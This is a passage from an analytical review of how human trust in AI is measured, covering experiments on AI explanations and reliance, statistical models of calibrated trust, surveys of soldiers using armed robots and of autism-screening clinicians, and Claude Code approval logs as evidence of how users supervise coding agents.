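Two larger experiments followed, one with the visual puzzles again and the other with logic questions from the law school admission test. Each student got one kind of help, with 20 students in each group. Everyone who had an AI saw six right answers and four wrong ones. Agreement is the share of the AI's right answers that students accepted, and recovery is the share of its wrong answers that they replaced with the correct one. The table gives the results of both experiments, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5. It leaves out the puzzle groups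 that saw only the AI's answer or a heat map of the image regions behind it.

| Task | Help besides the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| Puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |
| Logic | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| Logic | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
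| Logic | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Logic | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

On the puzzles, people who read an explanation caught fewer than half as many of the AI's mistakes as people who saw probabilities. This is not strong evidence that fluent explanations hide errors. In the revised statistics of August 2026, neither the difference in recovery across the four groups with an AI (p = 0.055) nor the difference in agreement (p = 0.21) was statistically significant. Each group saw only 80 wrong answers in total.

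The groups also saw mistakes by different systems, the language model's for people who read explanations and the specialised solver's for people who saw probabilities. If the solver tended to fail on puzzles that people find easier, the probability group would have recovered more often whatever the display. Students could also correctly reject the AI's answer and still not recover, because they had to find the right answer among eight options, and students without an AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles.

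On the logic questions, participants who saw explanations written by the AI did best on every measure, and they were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Their advantage in accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of them may be a copying error. Perhaps people can check a verbal explanation more easily against a verbal argument than against a picture. The experiments can't confirm this, because the AI, the explanations and the quality of the probabilities also differed between the tasks.

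The abstract of the first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper described trust, confidence and perceived clarity as poor predictors of how well people and AI perform together. The revision argues only that such ratings are not enough by themselves. This weaker claim fits the results better, because in both experiments the group with the highest average trust was also the most accurate of the groups that rated trust. But trust did not differ significantly between groups in either experiment, so these averages are little evidence for or against trust as a predictor.

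We also can't tell from the ratings whether anyone trusted the AI too much. Students who read its explanations of logic questions gave it 4.45 out of 5 for trust, although it got four of the ten questions wrong. That seems high, but the students may have been rating how useful the explanations were, which they had reason to be pleased with. Cohen and colleagues could also have asked the students to estimate how many of the ten answers were right, then compared the estimates with the true number, six.

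## Models that estimate what operators believe about an AI

An operator can misjudge an AI's accuracy by misjudging its general ability or which cases are hard for it. The calibration gap, which is estimated accuracy minus actual accuracy, doesn't separate these errors. Item-response models can separate them because they treat performance as ability minus difficulty. Researchers can fit one set of abilities and difficulties to the AI's actual results and another to the operator's expectations, then compare the two.

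### Ability, difficulty and belief on one scale

For the AI's actual performance, let

θ = a − d

where a is the AI's ability, d is the difficulty of a kind of case, and θ is the natural logarithm of the odds that the AI is right. (In the models of trust ratings, θ stood for trust itself.) The operator's expectations have the same form, θᵒ = aᵒ − dᵒ, where aᵒ is the ability the operator attributes to the AI and dᵒ is how hard they think the cases are for it. Miscalibration is then θᵒ − θ. The table shows it for the alert example.

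| Kind of alert | AI right | Log-odds | Operator's estimate | Log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 2.944 | 90% | 2.197 | −0.747 |
| Unusual | 57.5% | 0.302 | 80% | 1.386 | +1.084 |

In log-odds, the operator's estimates are 0.75 below the AI's actual level on routine alerts and 1.08 above it on unusual ones. The error on unusual alerts is therefore about 1.5 times the error on routine ones, but in percentage points it is 4.5 times as large. The ratios differ because log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, where a drop from 95% to 90% doubles the number of mistakes. Percentage points are easier to use for predicting how many errors will go uncaught.

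Setting the zero point of difficulty halfway between the two kinds of alert separates ability from difficulty. The AI's ability is then 1.62, routine alerts are 1.32 easier than the midpoint, and unusual alerts are 1.32 harder. The operator's estimates imply an ability of 1.79 and difficulties only 0.41 either side of the midpoint. The operator has the AI's general ability nearly right but greatly underestimates how much harder unusual alerts are for it, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not correct the error.

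The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to the ability and to every difficulty leaves θ unchanged. This can hide miscalibration. If researchers fit actual results and expectations separately and set average ability to 0 in both models, an overestimate shared by all operators will appear as lower perceived difficulty rather than higher perceived ability. Comparing θᵒ with θ, or using the same difficulties in both models, is safer. The two estimates in the example also cannot show whether the operator thinks unusual alerts are harder or thinks the AI has a separate, weaker skill for them.

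### Guessing a partner's trivia score

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used models of this kind to compare what people expect of an AI and of another person. They asked 203 online workers in the United States to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two-thirds then saw both actual scores. Participants earned a larger bonus for more accurate estimates of their partner's score.

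The human partners were the five best and five worst performers in a pilot study with 34 people. The researchers chose language models with similar accuracy on each topic, so that any difference in expectations would not come from a difference in performance.

Participants who received no feedback expected an AI partner to score 3.0 points more than they thought they had scored themselves, and a human partner to score 0.8 points more. With feedback, people adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points (5% of the maximum score) higher than equally accurate human partners. For inaccurate partners, the gap was about 0.2 points.

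Feedback did little to correct people's estimates of their own scores. At the end, participants with an inaccurate partner still predicted similar scores for themselves and the partner, although these partners scored about three points lower than the average participant. A person who made the same mistake when deciding whose answer to use would defer to the partner too often.

In Kelly and colleagues' model, a latent level θ gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into 13 equal bands, one for each possible score from 0 to 12, and adds random error. For example, a perceived level of 1.39 gives a probability of 0.80, which falls in the band for a score of 10. The researchers fitted equations of the same form to actual scores, self-estimates and estimates of the partner.

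They then tested whether people attribute one general ability to a partner or a separate ability for each topic. They fitted both models, leaving out each participant's last four estimates of the partner's score, and compared how well the models predicted those estimates. The table gives the average log-likelihood, which is higher for better predictions.

| Model | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
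| Every score equally likely | −2.56 | −2.56 |
| One perceived ability | −1.81 | −1.82 |
| One perceived ability per topic | −1.74 | −1.72 |

Giving the model separate abilities improved its predictions slightly. For AI partners, the typical probability that it gave to a participant's actual estimate rose from about 16% to 18%, compared with 8% for random guessing. The one-ability model can represent any belief that participants share, such as that mathematics is easy for an AI, because it uses the same difficulties for everyone. Separate abilities therefore help only if participants differ about where their partners are strong. They might differ just because each remembers the latest score they saw on each topic, so the better fit doesn't show how people form their expectations.

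People's estimates of their partner's ability were more closely correlated across topics for AI partners than for human ones, although the correlations between actual abilities were similar. People with an inaccurate AI partner lowered their estimates on all four topics after the first round, even on the two where their initial estimates were too low. An operator who reacted this way to the alert AI's errors on unusual alerts would also start to doubt it on routine ones.

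Kelly and colleagues interpret the correlations as a tendency to expect a single general intelligence from an AI. The correlations could be misleading for two reasons. They are calculated across people, so they would also be high if participants disagreed strongly about how capable AI is in general, even if each participant expected its ability to vary by topic. The researchers also chose a language model separately for each topic, so the "AI" could have combined several systems. It may be reasonable to expect more uniform results from a single system.

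The researchers also tested whether people judge a partner by starting from their own performance. For human partners, the best model added an offset for each topic to the participant's view of their own ability. For AI partners, a model that ignored self-perception predicted slightly better (−2.13 against −2.18). But among participants who received no feedback, the offset model predicted slightly better for AI partners too (−1.72 against −1.77). People who receive no feedback may therefore judge an AI by comparison with themselves.

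Kelly and colleagues could separate ability from difficulty because many people answered and judged the same question sets. However, participants never had to decide whether to use a partner's answer, so the models don't show whether someone who expects 10 right answers out of 12 would rely on the AI.

### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item-response models to study how well people perform with an AI, not what they expect of it. Their model gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with an AI, while accounting for the difficulty of each question. A simple version is

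log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty

log-odds of a right answer with the AI = collaborative ability − difficulty

Suppose two analysts working alone each get 70% of a set of alerts right, but with the AI one gets 79% right and the other 86%. Their solo abilities are equal, but the second analyst's collaborative ability is 0.49 higher.

In data from 667 people solving reasoning problems, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People with high solo ability did best overall, but those with low solo ability gained most. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a 2026 paper by Riedl and Rosas, reports that treating solo and collaborative ability as distinct improved an estimate of how well the statistical model would predict new answers by 50.9, about five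 times its standard error. This is strong evidence that the two abilities differ, though they could still be closely related.

Copying the AI's answers does not easily explain people's gains. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, with an estimated effect of 0.80 (plausible range 0.59 to 1.01). If this is in log-odds, as is usual in these models, the odds of a right answer roughly doubled. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80). However, some of the improvement may have come from looking at a question a second time.

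Riedl and Weidmann link collaborative ability to theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think. Theory of mind predicted how well people performed with the AI but not how well they performed alone. Riedl and Rosas report that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero gained nothing from the AI, but their estimate of the benefit (−0.07, range −0.84 to 0.70) leaves a sizeable benefit possible.

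Researchers can estimate people's individual and collaborative abilities separately only if the same people work both with and without the AI. To tell whether someone is good at working with AI in general or only with one system, they would also need to observe that person with several systems. Collaborative ability also differs from trust, because one analyst may get more from the AI than another who trusts it equally, by asking better questions or noticing more of its mistakes.

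### Trust as the weight given to the AI's evidence

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 70% chance that an alert is a real problem, and an AI reports that it is 95% sure the alert is harmless. The operator's log-odds for a real problem are 0.85 and the AI's are −2.94. If the two judgements rest on separate evidence and the operator gives the AI's judgement full weight, the log-odds add up to −2.10, or an 11% chance of a real problem. If the operator gives the AI's judgement only 0.285 of its full weight, the sum is almost zero, which leaves the operator undecided at about 50%.

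The figure 0.285 is an estimate by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a worker's decision depends on the sign of

wₕ × (worker's log-odds) + wₐ × (AI's log-odds)

where wₕ and wₐ are the weights the worker gives to each source. Trust, written β, multiplies the weight that a rational worker with the same beliefs would give to the AI. A β of 1 means no discount, below 1 is undertrust and above 1 is overtrust.

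Kong and colleagues do not treat trust as a belief about the AI's ability, so it differs from Kelly and colleagues' perceived ability. They explain that if an AI reports well-calibrated probabilities, a report of 95% already reflects how strong its evidence is in that case. A worker who thought the AI was weak would expect it to report 95% less often, but would have no reason to discount the figure. Such a belief would not affect decisions in their model, so nobody could estimate it from those decisions. The argument applies less well to an AI that gives only an answer, because the worker then has to judge how strong its evidence is.

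The model also accounts for evidence that the worker and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who counts key test results twice, not realising that the AI's recommendation already takes them into account. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Double counting evidence can reverse a decision. Suppose a log entry that both the operator and the AI have seen adds 1 to the log-odds that an alert is a real problem. Evidence that only the operator noticed subtracts 1.5, and evidence that only the AI used adds 0.1. The total is −0.4, so the alert is probably harmless. The operator's evidence alone gives −0.5, and the AI's gives 1.1. If the operator adds these two figures, the log entry counts twice and the result is 0.6, which wrongly points to a real problem. In this case distrust would correct the decision,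 because an operator who gave the AI's evidence 0.4 of its full weight would reach −0.06.

Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has, and let α be the worker's awareness of this overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If τₕ and τₐ measure how informative the worker's and the AI's evidence are, the weights are

wₕ = (τₕ − τₐαλ) / (τₕ − τₐα²λ²)

wₐ = β × τₕ(1 − αλ) / (τₕ − τₐα²λ²)

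When half the AI's evidence overlaps with the worker's and both sources are equally informative, a worker who is fully aware of the overlap and applies no discount gives each source a weight of 0.67. A worker who ignores the overlap gives their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β.

For a worker who completely ignores the overlap λ between their own evidence and the AI's, access to the AI can lower accuracy only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the weight the worker gives the AI. At an overlap of 0.9, a worker who gives the AI full weight (β = 1) does worse with it than alone unless its evidence is at least 80% as informative as their own. If β is 0.5, this threshold falls to 60%. In this model, full trust therefore does not always produce the best decisions.

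Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann's data used the same two models, and the studies may well share participants. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 cases in which a worker answered alone, saw the AI's response and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% on the first answer to 82.4% on the second. They based the worker's log-odds on three-level confidence ratings, and the AI's on how often it got the same question right in up to 50 attempts.

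Trust was estimated at 0.285, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.32, and a second method gave 0.254. The result depends somewhat on how the researchers treat questions that the AI always gets right, because the log-odds for those questions are infinite. Different cut-offs gave values between 0.22 and 0.37, all well below 1.

Workers adopted GPT-4o's answer in 70% of disagreements, so the low weight does not mean that they followed the AI only a quarter of the time. A low weight can also have causes other than distrust. Workers saw one response to each question, not the AI's record over 50 attempts, so they may not have been able to tell its strong answers from its weak ones. Inattention and slips would also weaken the link between the AI's accuracy and the workers' final answers, which would lower the model's estimate of trust.

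To separate trust from awareness, the researchers compared two AI systems whose evidence overlaps with the workers' to different degrees. A worker who is aware of the overlap should give less weight to the system that overlaps more. The comparison worked poorly. One method put awareness at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest possible value, and they disagreed about which system overlapped more. The data therefore provide some information about how much weight workers gave the AI, but very little about whether they noticed shared evidence.

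Kong and colleagues rule out the possibility that workers ignore overlap completely, because the version of the model that assumes this fits much worse. However, that version also fixes the weight workers give their own evidence at exactly 1, so it could fit badly just because some workers misjudge their own answers. ChatBench does not demonstrate harm from double counting, because all the overlap estimates are below 0.5, and at a trust level of 0.285 the AI would do harm only if the overlap were above 0.86.

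The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's and the AI's answers using the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to the AI's own 88.4%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the real workers, who could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense. More trust in the AI would probably have helped the people using GPT-4o, but not those using Llama.

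### How successes and failures change trust

All the models so far treat a person's trust as fixed, or estimate it separately at different times. A model of change needs a rule for what a person learns from each success or failure. One rational rule is Bayesian updating, which the newcomer to the alert AI used to combine what they had heard with what they saw. In its simplest form, it gives

estimate = (m × starting estimate + successes) / (m + number of cases seen)

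where m is the number of cases that the starting estimate is worth to the person. The newcomer started at 80% with an m of 10. If the AI gets the first alert right, the estimate rises to 9/11, or 81.8%. If it gets the alert wrong, the estimate falls to 8/11, or 72.7%.

The fall is four times as large as the rise, but the newcomer is not overreacting. If the AI is right 80% of the time, successes are four times as common as failures, so the changes balance out. Finding that one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it therefore does not show that people judge AI systems too harshly. To show that, researchers need to compare the changes with those a rational person would make from the same starting point.

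The same rule can help interpret Kelly and colleagues' results. Participants' initial expectations of AI and human partners differed by about 2.2 points. If people gave those expectations as much weight as feedback on about 70 questions, then feedback on 180 questions would reduce the difference to 0.6, as observed. A gap that persists after feedback is therefore not in itself irrational, though these participants may not have followed such a rule.

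Bayesian updating in this form ignores the order of events. Another rule gives recent events more weight:

new trust = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old trust

Here the outcome is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and r determines how quickly the person forgets. With a starting value of 0 and an r of 0.2, trust after ten alerts with two failures is 0.77 if the failures come first but 0.17 if they come last. Forgetting is sensible if the AI may have changed, for instance after an update, but otherwise it discards useful evidence.

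### Rating trust after every decision

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked people's trust over 30 decisions. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

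A person's trust rating predicted what they did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the three experimental settings, ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer.

These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.425 in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, though they are much higher, because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated trust levels with the average switch rate at each level. Suppose all 11 ratings are equally common and the switch rate rises steadily from 30% at a rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10. The correlation between ratings and average switch rates is then 1, but the correlation between ratings and individual decisions is only 0.25. The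 averages also combine different people, so they don't show how much a doctor's reliance changes with that doctor's own trust.

The researchers then used the ratings to decide when the AI should give an explanation. If trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and if trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group, this lowered under-reliance when trust was low from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance when trust was high from 56.4% to 42.4%. In the earlier experiments with the simulated AI, showing such explanations every time generally helped less.

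Trust ratings therefore seem useful for timing an intervention. The effect sizes are less certain, because the explanations may also have changed who later reported low or high trust. If so, the low-trust moments in each group may have come from different kinds of people.

Asking for a rating after every decision is impractical in most jobs, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict the ratings from what had happened. They tuned five methods on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30. The table gives each method's correlation with the actual ratings and its F1 score for detecting moments of high and low trust. An F1 score of 1 means the method found every such moment and raised no false alarms.

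| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's so far | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Outcomes, with recent ones weighted more | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| The same, also weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| Regression model of each change in trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

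Even the regression model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings. One likely reason is that people begin with different levels of trust, whereas the methods that weight recent outcomes start everyone at 0. Weighting outcomes by the AI's confidence made almost no difference, so we can't tell from these data whether the rule with or without that weighting is closer to how people update.

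These models estimate how fast an operator's trust changes, based on how their ratings move after the AI succeeds or fails. The limits of the rating scale can distort these estimates. On a scale that ends at 10, an operator who has already given a 10 can't give a higher rating after another success but can give a lower one after a failure. A model fitted to these ratings could estimate a larger effect for failures than for successes, even if both changed the operator's trust equally.

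### What repeated questions can change

Asking people to rate their trust 30 times may affect how they behave. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by comparing people who gave ratings with people who did not. Those who gave ratings switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of disagreements, compared with 49.9% for the others. Their over-reliance was 34.8%, compared with 37.2%, and their accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 60.2%. These differences are small, so the questions probably did not change behaviour much in this task.

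This comparison can't show whether repetition changed the ratings. People may remember their last rating and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make their trust look too stable. Or they may think a question asked right after a mistake calls for a lower number, which would make their trust look too changeable. Researchers could test for both effects by asking some participants only once, each at a randomly chosen point, and comparing their answers with those of people who had rated every decision up to the same point.

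The meaning of a rating can also change over time. An analyst who gives an AI 7 out of 10 on the first day may mean that it seems as good as other software she has used. After a month she knows what a very dependable AI looks like, and a 7 may now require more trust. In an item-response model, this means her thresholds have risen. If her trust and all her thresholds rise by 0.5, her expected ratings stay the same, so a researcher won't see that her trust has grown.

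Several items would reveal the drift only if some thresholds moved more than others. It helps to add a question whose answer has a fixed meaning, such as how many of the next 20 unusual alerts the AI will get right. Participants in Kelly and colleagues' study gave estimates of this kind, and a prediction of ten right out of 12 means the same in the last round as in the first.

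## Measuring trust among working operators

Most studies of trust in AI use students and online workers as participants, including 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. These results may not hold for trained operators, who know the job and may bear the consequences of the AI's mistakes. Because operators are employees or soldiers, some may give the answers they think their superiors want. Operators are also few and busy, so researchers can rarely collect the hundreds of questionnaires needed to check that a scale works the same way for operators as for novices.

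### Soldiers and armed robots

In 2023 the US Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. No established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI existed at the time, according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. A US Army laboratory took on the work for armed systems. It collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*). The main systems were armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns.

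| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone and watched live fire | After each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After the simulation |
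| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission planning in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or practised with an armed robot (6) | Before and after training, and after hands-on use |

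The questionnaires before training are valuable because they record what soldiers expected before seeing the system work. Mezzacappa and colleagues also spent a month with one group of soldiers, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they planned, fought and reviewed their missions. They also measured performance and reliance in the virtual environment. However, they were still analysing the data and published no trust scores, so the paper doesn't show whether the soldiers' trust matched what the robots could do.

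The laboratory wrote its own survey because it judged existing scales too general for weapons in battle. A major and a sergeant first class helped develop it. Soldiers had to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they would otherwise depend on, for tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and not firing on their own side. The survey combined ratings from 1 to 5 with true-or-false and short-answer questions.

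Comparing the AI with a fellow soldier makes the questions concrete, but the answers then depend on the fellow soldier as well as the AI. Two soldiers who trust the AI equally may answer differently because one has an excellent partner and the other has a careless one.

The researchers ran a factor analysis on answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the integration event, which had 67 participants between them. They extracted four factors:

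1. Whether the device follows the mission plan and functions properly.
2. Whether it is negligent or dangerous.
3. How it compares with a soldier.
4. An "odd outcome" on which positive questions about trust had negative loadings.

Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suggested that a few confusing or double-barrelled questions might be part of the reason.

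If the fourth factor's main items were all positive statements about trust, it could be an ordinary trust factor that the software reported with its sign reversed. The direction of a factor is arbitrary, so reversing the sign of all its loadings fits the answers equally well. The factor would be puzzling only if, after this reversal, people who scored high on it tended to score low on the other favourable factors. The paper doesn't report the loadings or the correlations between factors, so readers can't check this.

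### Small samples, broken robots and double-barrelled questions

Sixty-seven people are too few to settle how many factors the survey has. If two items have a true correlation of 0.3, a sample of this size could easily produce a correlation anywhere from 0.06 to 0.50. Factor analysis uses the correlations between all the items, so it can turn chance patterns into factors. Counting several questionnaires from each soldier would only add forms from the same 67 people.

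An item-response model would have similar trouble, since only two or three of the soldiers might choose the lowest answer to a question.

The soldiers at the three events also used different systems. If some systems worked much better than others, that difference alone would make the items correlate, as in Scharowski and colleagues' video study.

Equipment failures added to the problems at the live-fire event, which had the most promising design. The researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, so they could have tested whether trust followed performance. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to align the weapon's sights and complete a round of practice.

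Even if the drones had worked, each group would have had only six soldiers, so the average ratings of two groups would have had to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about as large as the differences McGrath and colleagues found between stories in which an AI served its customer well and stories in which it failed the customer.

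A breakdown is still useful evidence, since soldiers have good reason to distrust a weapon that breaks. But a low rating afterwards could reflect a weak rotor rather than poor target recognition, and an engineer would need to know which. If soldiers whose robots fail skip the final questionnaire, the remaining ratings will overstate trust.

A double-barrelled item combines two questions but allows only one answer. Suppose a survey included the statement "The robot would follow orders and avoid hitting friendly soldiers". A soldier who believes the first half but not the second could reasonably choose any answer from 1 to 5. Her answer depends on two beliefs, so the item can load on two factors or on neither. In an item-response model, it will probably have low discrimination, and its thresholds won't correspond to a level of either belief. Splitting the statement into two items would solve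 this problem, which would persist even with more respondents.

### How sure an AI must be before a soldier acts

The same laboratory tried a question with a more definite unit, percentage of confidence. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes an 18-item questionnaire in which 22 soldiers stated what percentage of confidence an AI would have to report before they took action. They answered for a human target, a four-legged robot and a vehicle at different phases of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. In a 16-item pilot version, ten soldiers answered the same question under two rules of engagement. Under "weapons tight", soldiers may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any target they have not identified as friendly.

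Like the decision to follow the alert AI, the required percentage depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, not only on how much the soldier distrusts the AI. If attacking the wrong target is nine times as bad as failing to act against a real one, a soldier should act only when the probability that the target is real is above 90%. Even a soldier who takes the AI's reports at face value will therefore require a reported confidence of 90%.

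Suppose another soldier sees the costs in the same way but gives the AI's evidence only half its full weight, as in Kong and colleagues' model of trust. If he thinks the target has a 50% chance of being real before he sees the AI's report, the AI must report twice the log-odds to convince him (4.39 instead of 2.20), which is a confidence of 98.8%. A third soldier who trusts the AI's reports completely but considers a wrong attack 81 times as bad as a missed one would also require 98.8%. Researchers can't tell from the questionnaire alone whether a soldier distrusts the AI or is cautious about killing the wrong person.

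To separate trust from other influences on the confidence a soldier requires, researchers could also ask soldiers how often the AI is right when it reports 90% confidence. An answer of 70% would indicate that the soldier discounts its reports. Changing the rules of engagement doesn't change the AI, so if a soldier requires 95% under one rule and 80% under the other, the difference probably reflects the rules rather than trust. Differences between human targets and vehicles are harder to interpret, because soldiers may both think the AI recognises vehicles better and consider mistakes about people worse.

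In a separate free-text questionnaire, 88 soldiers gave advice to engineers developing such weapons. They most often asked for systems that were reliable and simple to use and did not slow the unit down. They also wanted to be able to stop the weapon, and one wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". The general-purpose scales cover dependability but have almost no items on being able to stop a system, so these answers are a good source of new ones.

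### Clinicians rating an AI case by case

Clinicians also have expertise, and researchers can ask them about individual cases without taking over a training ground. Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, surveyed 55 professionals in Japan who assess children for autism and had an average of 19 years' experience. Each watched two short videos of a child drawing an upside-down triangle on a tablet, and each video came with an AI's verdict of low or high risk. After each video, they gave their own verdict, then rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in it and their trust in the AI's decision.

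Participants' trust averaged 3.84, but their confidence in their own verdicts averaged only 2.45. Expert clinicians had chosen the cases for their ambiguity. The participants' verdicts matched the AI's in 57 of 110 judgements, about the number expected by chance.

Each additional year of experience lowered professionals' trust rating of the AI by 0.046 points, or about half a point per decade, when age and the other characteristics stayed the same. But people get older as they gain experience, and in the same model each year of age raised the rating by 0.024 points, although the true effect of age could easily be zero. Someone ten years older with ten more years' experience would therefore rate the AI only about 0.22 points lower, so the evidence that veterans are more sceptical is weaker than the experience estimate alone suggests.

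Participants' trust in the AI was 0.30 points higher for each additional point of confidence in their own verdicts. This is surprising, because a confident person who disagrees with the AI has a good reason to distrust it. Some people may give higher ratings on every scale, or a case that seems clear may raise both ratings. The researchers could check whether confidence raises trust only when the person and the AI agree, but their model did not include agreement.

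The trust ratings mostly reflected the person giving them, even though they concerned separate cases. Participants' characteristics, their confidence and stable differences between them accounted for 84% of the variation in trust. The remaining 16% came from other changes between one person's two ratings. The study used only two cases, both ambiguous, so this doesn't mean that clinicians generally ignore the details of a case.

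Ohmoto and colleagues suggest that the lower trust of experienced professionals may be well calibrated, but their data can't show whether it is. They told participants about the AI's earlier results, in which it identified about 90% of children with autism and wrongly flagged none of the others. Those figures are weak evidence of its accuracy on cases that experts chose because they were hard, and two cases are too few to measure that accuracy. They also measured trust with a single item and did not test whether anyone would change a verdict because of the AI.

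### What approval logs can add

Software records how people behave during their own work without interrupting them. Users of AI agents that write and run code, for example, can approve each action, let the agent proceed alone or interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The Decoder reports that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's turns.

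Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which could suggest both growing trust and growing distrust. The likely explanation is that they supervise differently. A user who reviews each action before it runs can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. A researcher who logged only one of the two behaviours would miss this change in supervision.

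The rise in automatic approval may also have causes other than trust. Anthropic notes that the default settings required users to approve each action, so part of the rise may reflect users changing the settings to suit their preferences. And if users who disliked the agent stopped using it early, the average rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if nobody's behaviour changed.

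The company's later report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), found that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The 97% approval rate alone does not show that users were careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only that one would approve 99.9%.

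To measure care, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused. In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so repetition seems to matter. The testers had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Even so, the test shows far more about over-reliance than the approval rate does, because it compares behaviour with a known right answer.

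### What official test guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding rules for testing AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions. Evaluators must assess how often the system performs its tasks correctly and whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it operates outside its expected limits. They must also assess whether users have confidence in the system and can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover assistants built on language models.

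The manual lists confidence and accuracy separately, so an evaluator could record high confidence and mediocre accuracy without asking whether the accuracy justifies the confidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends measuring trust across operational conditions and evaluating its calibration against the system's performance, but it gives no method for comparing a rating with an accuracy figure.

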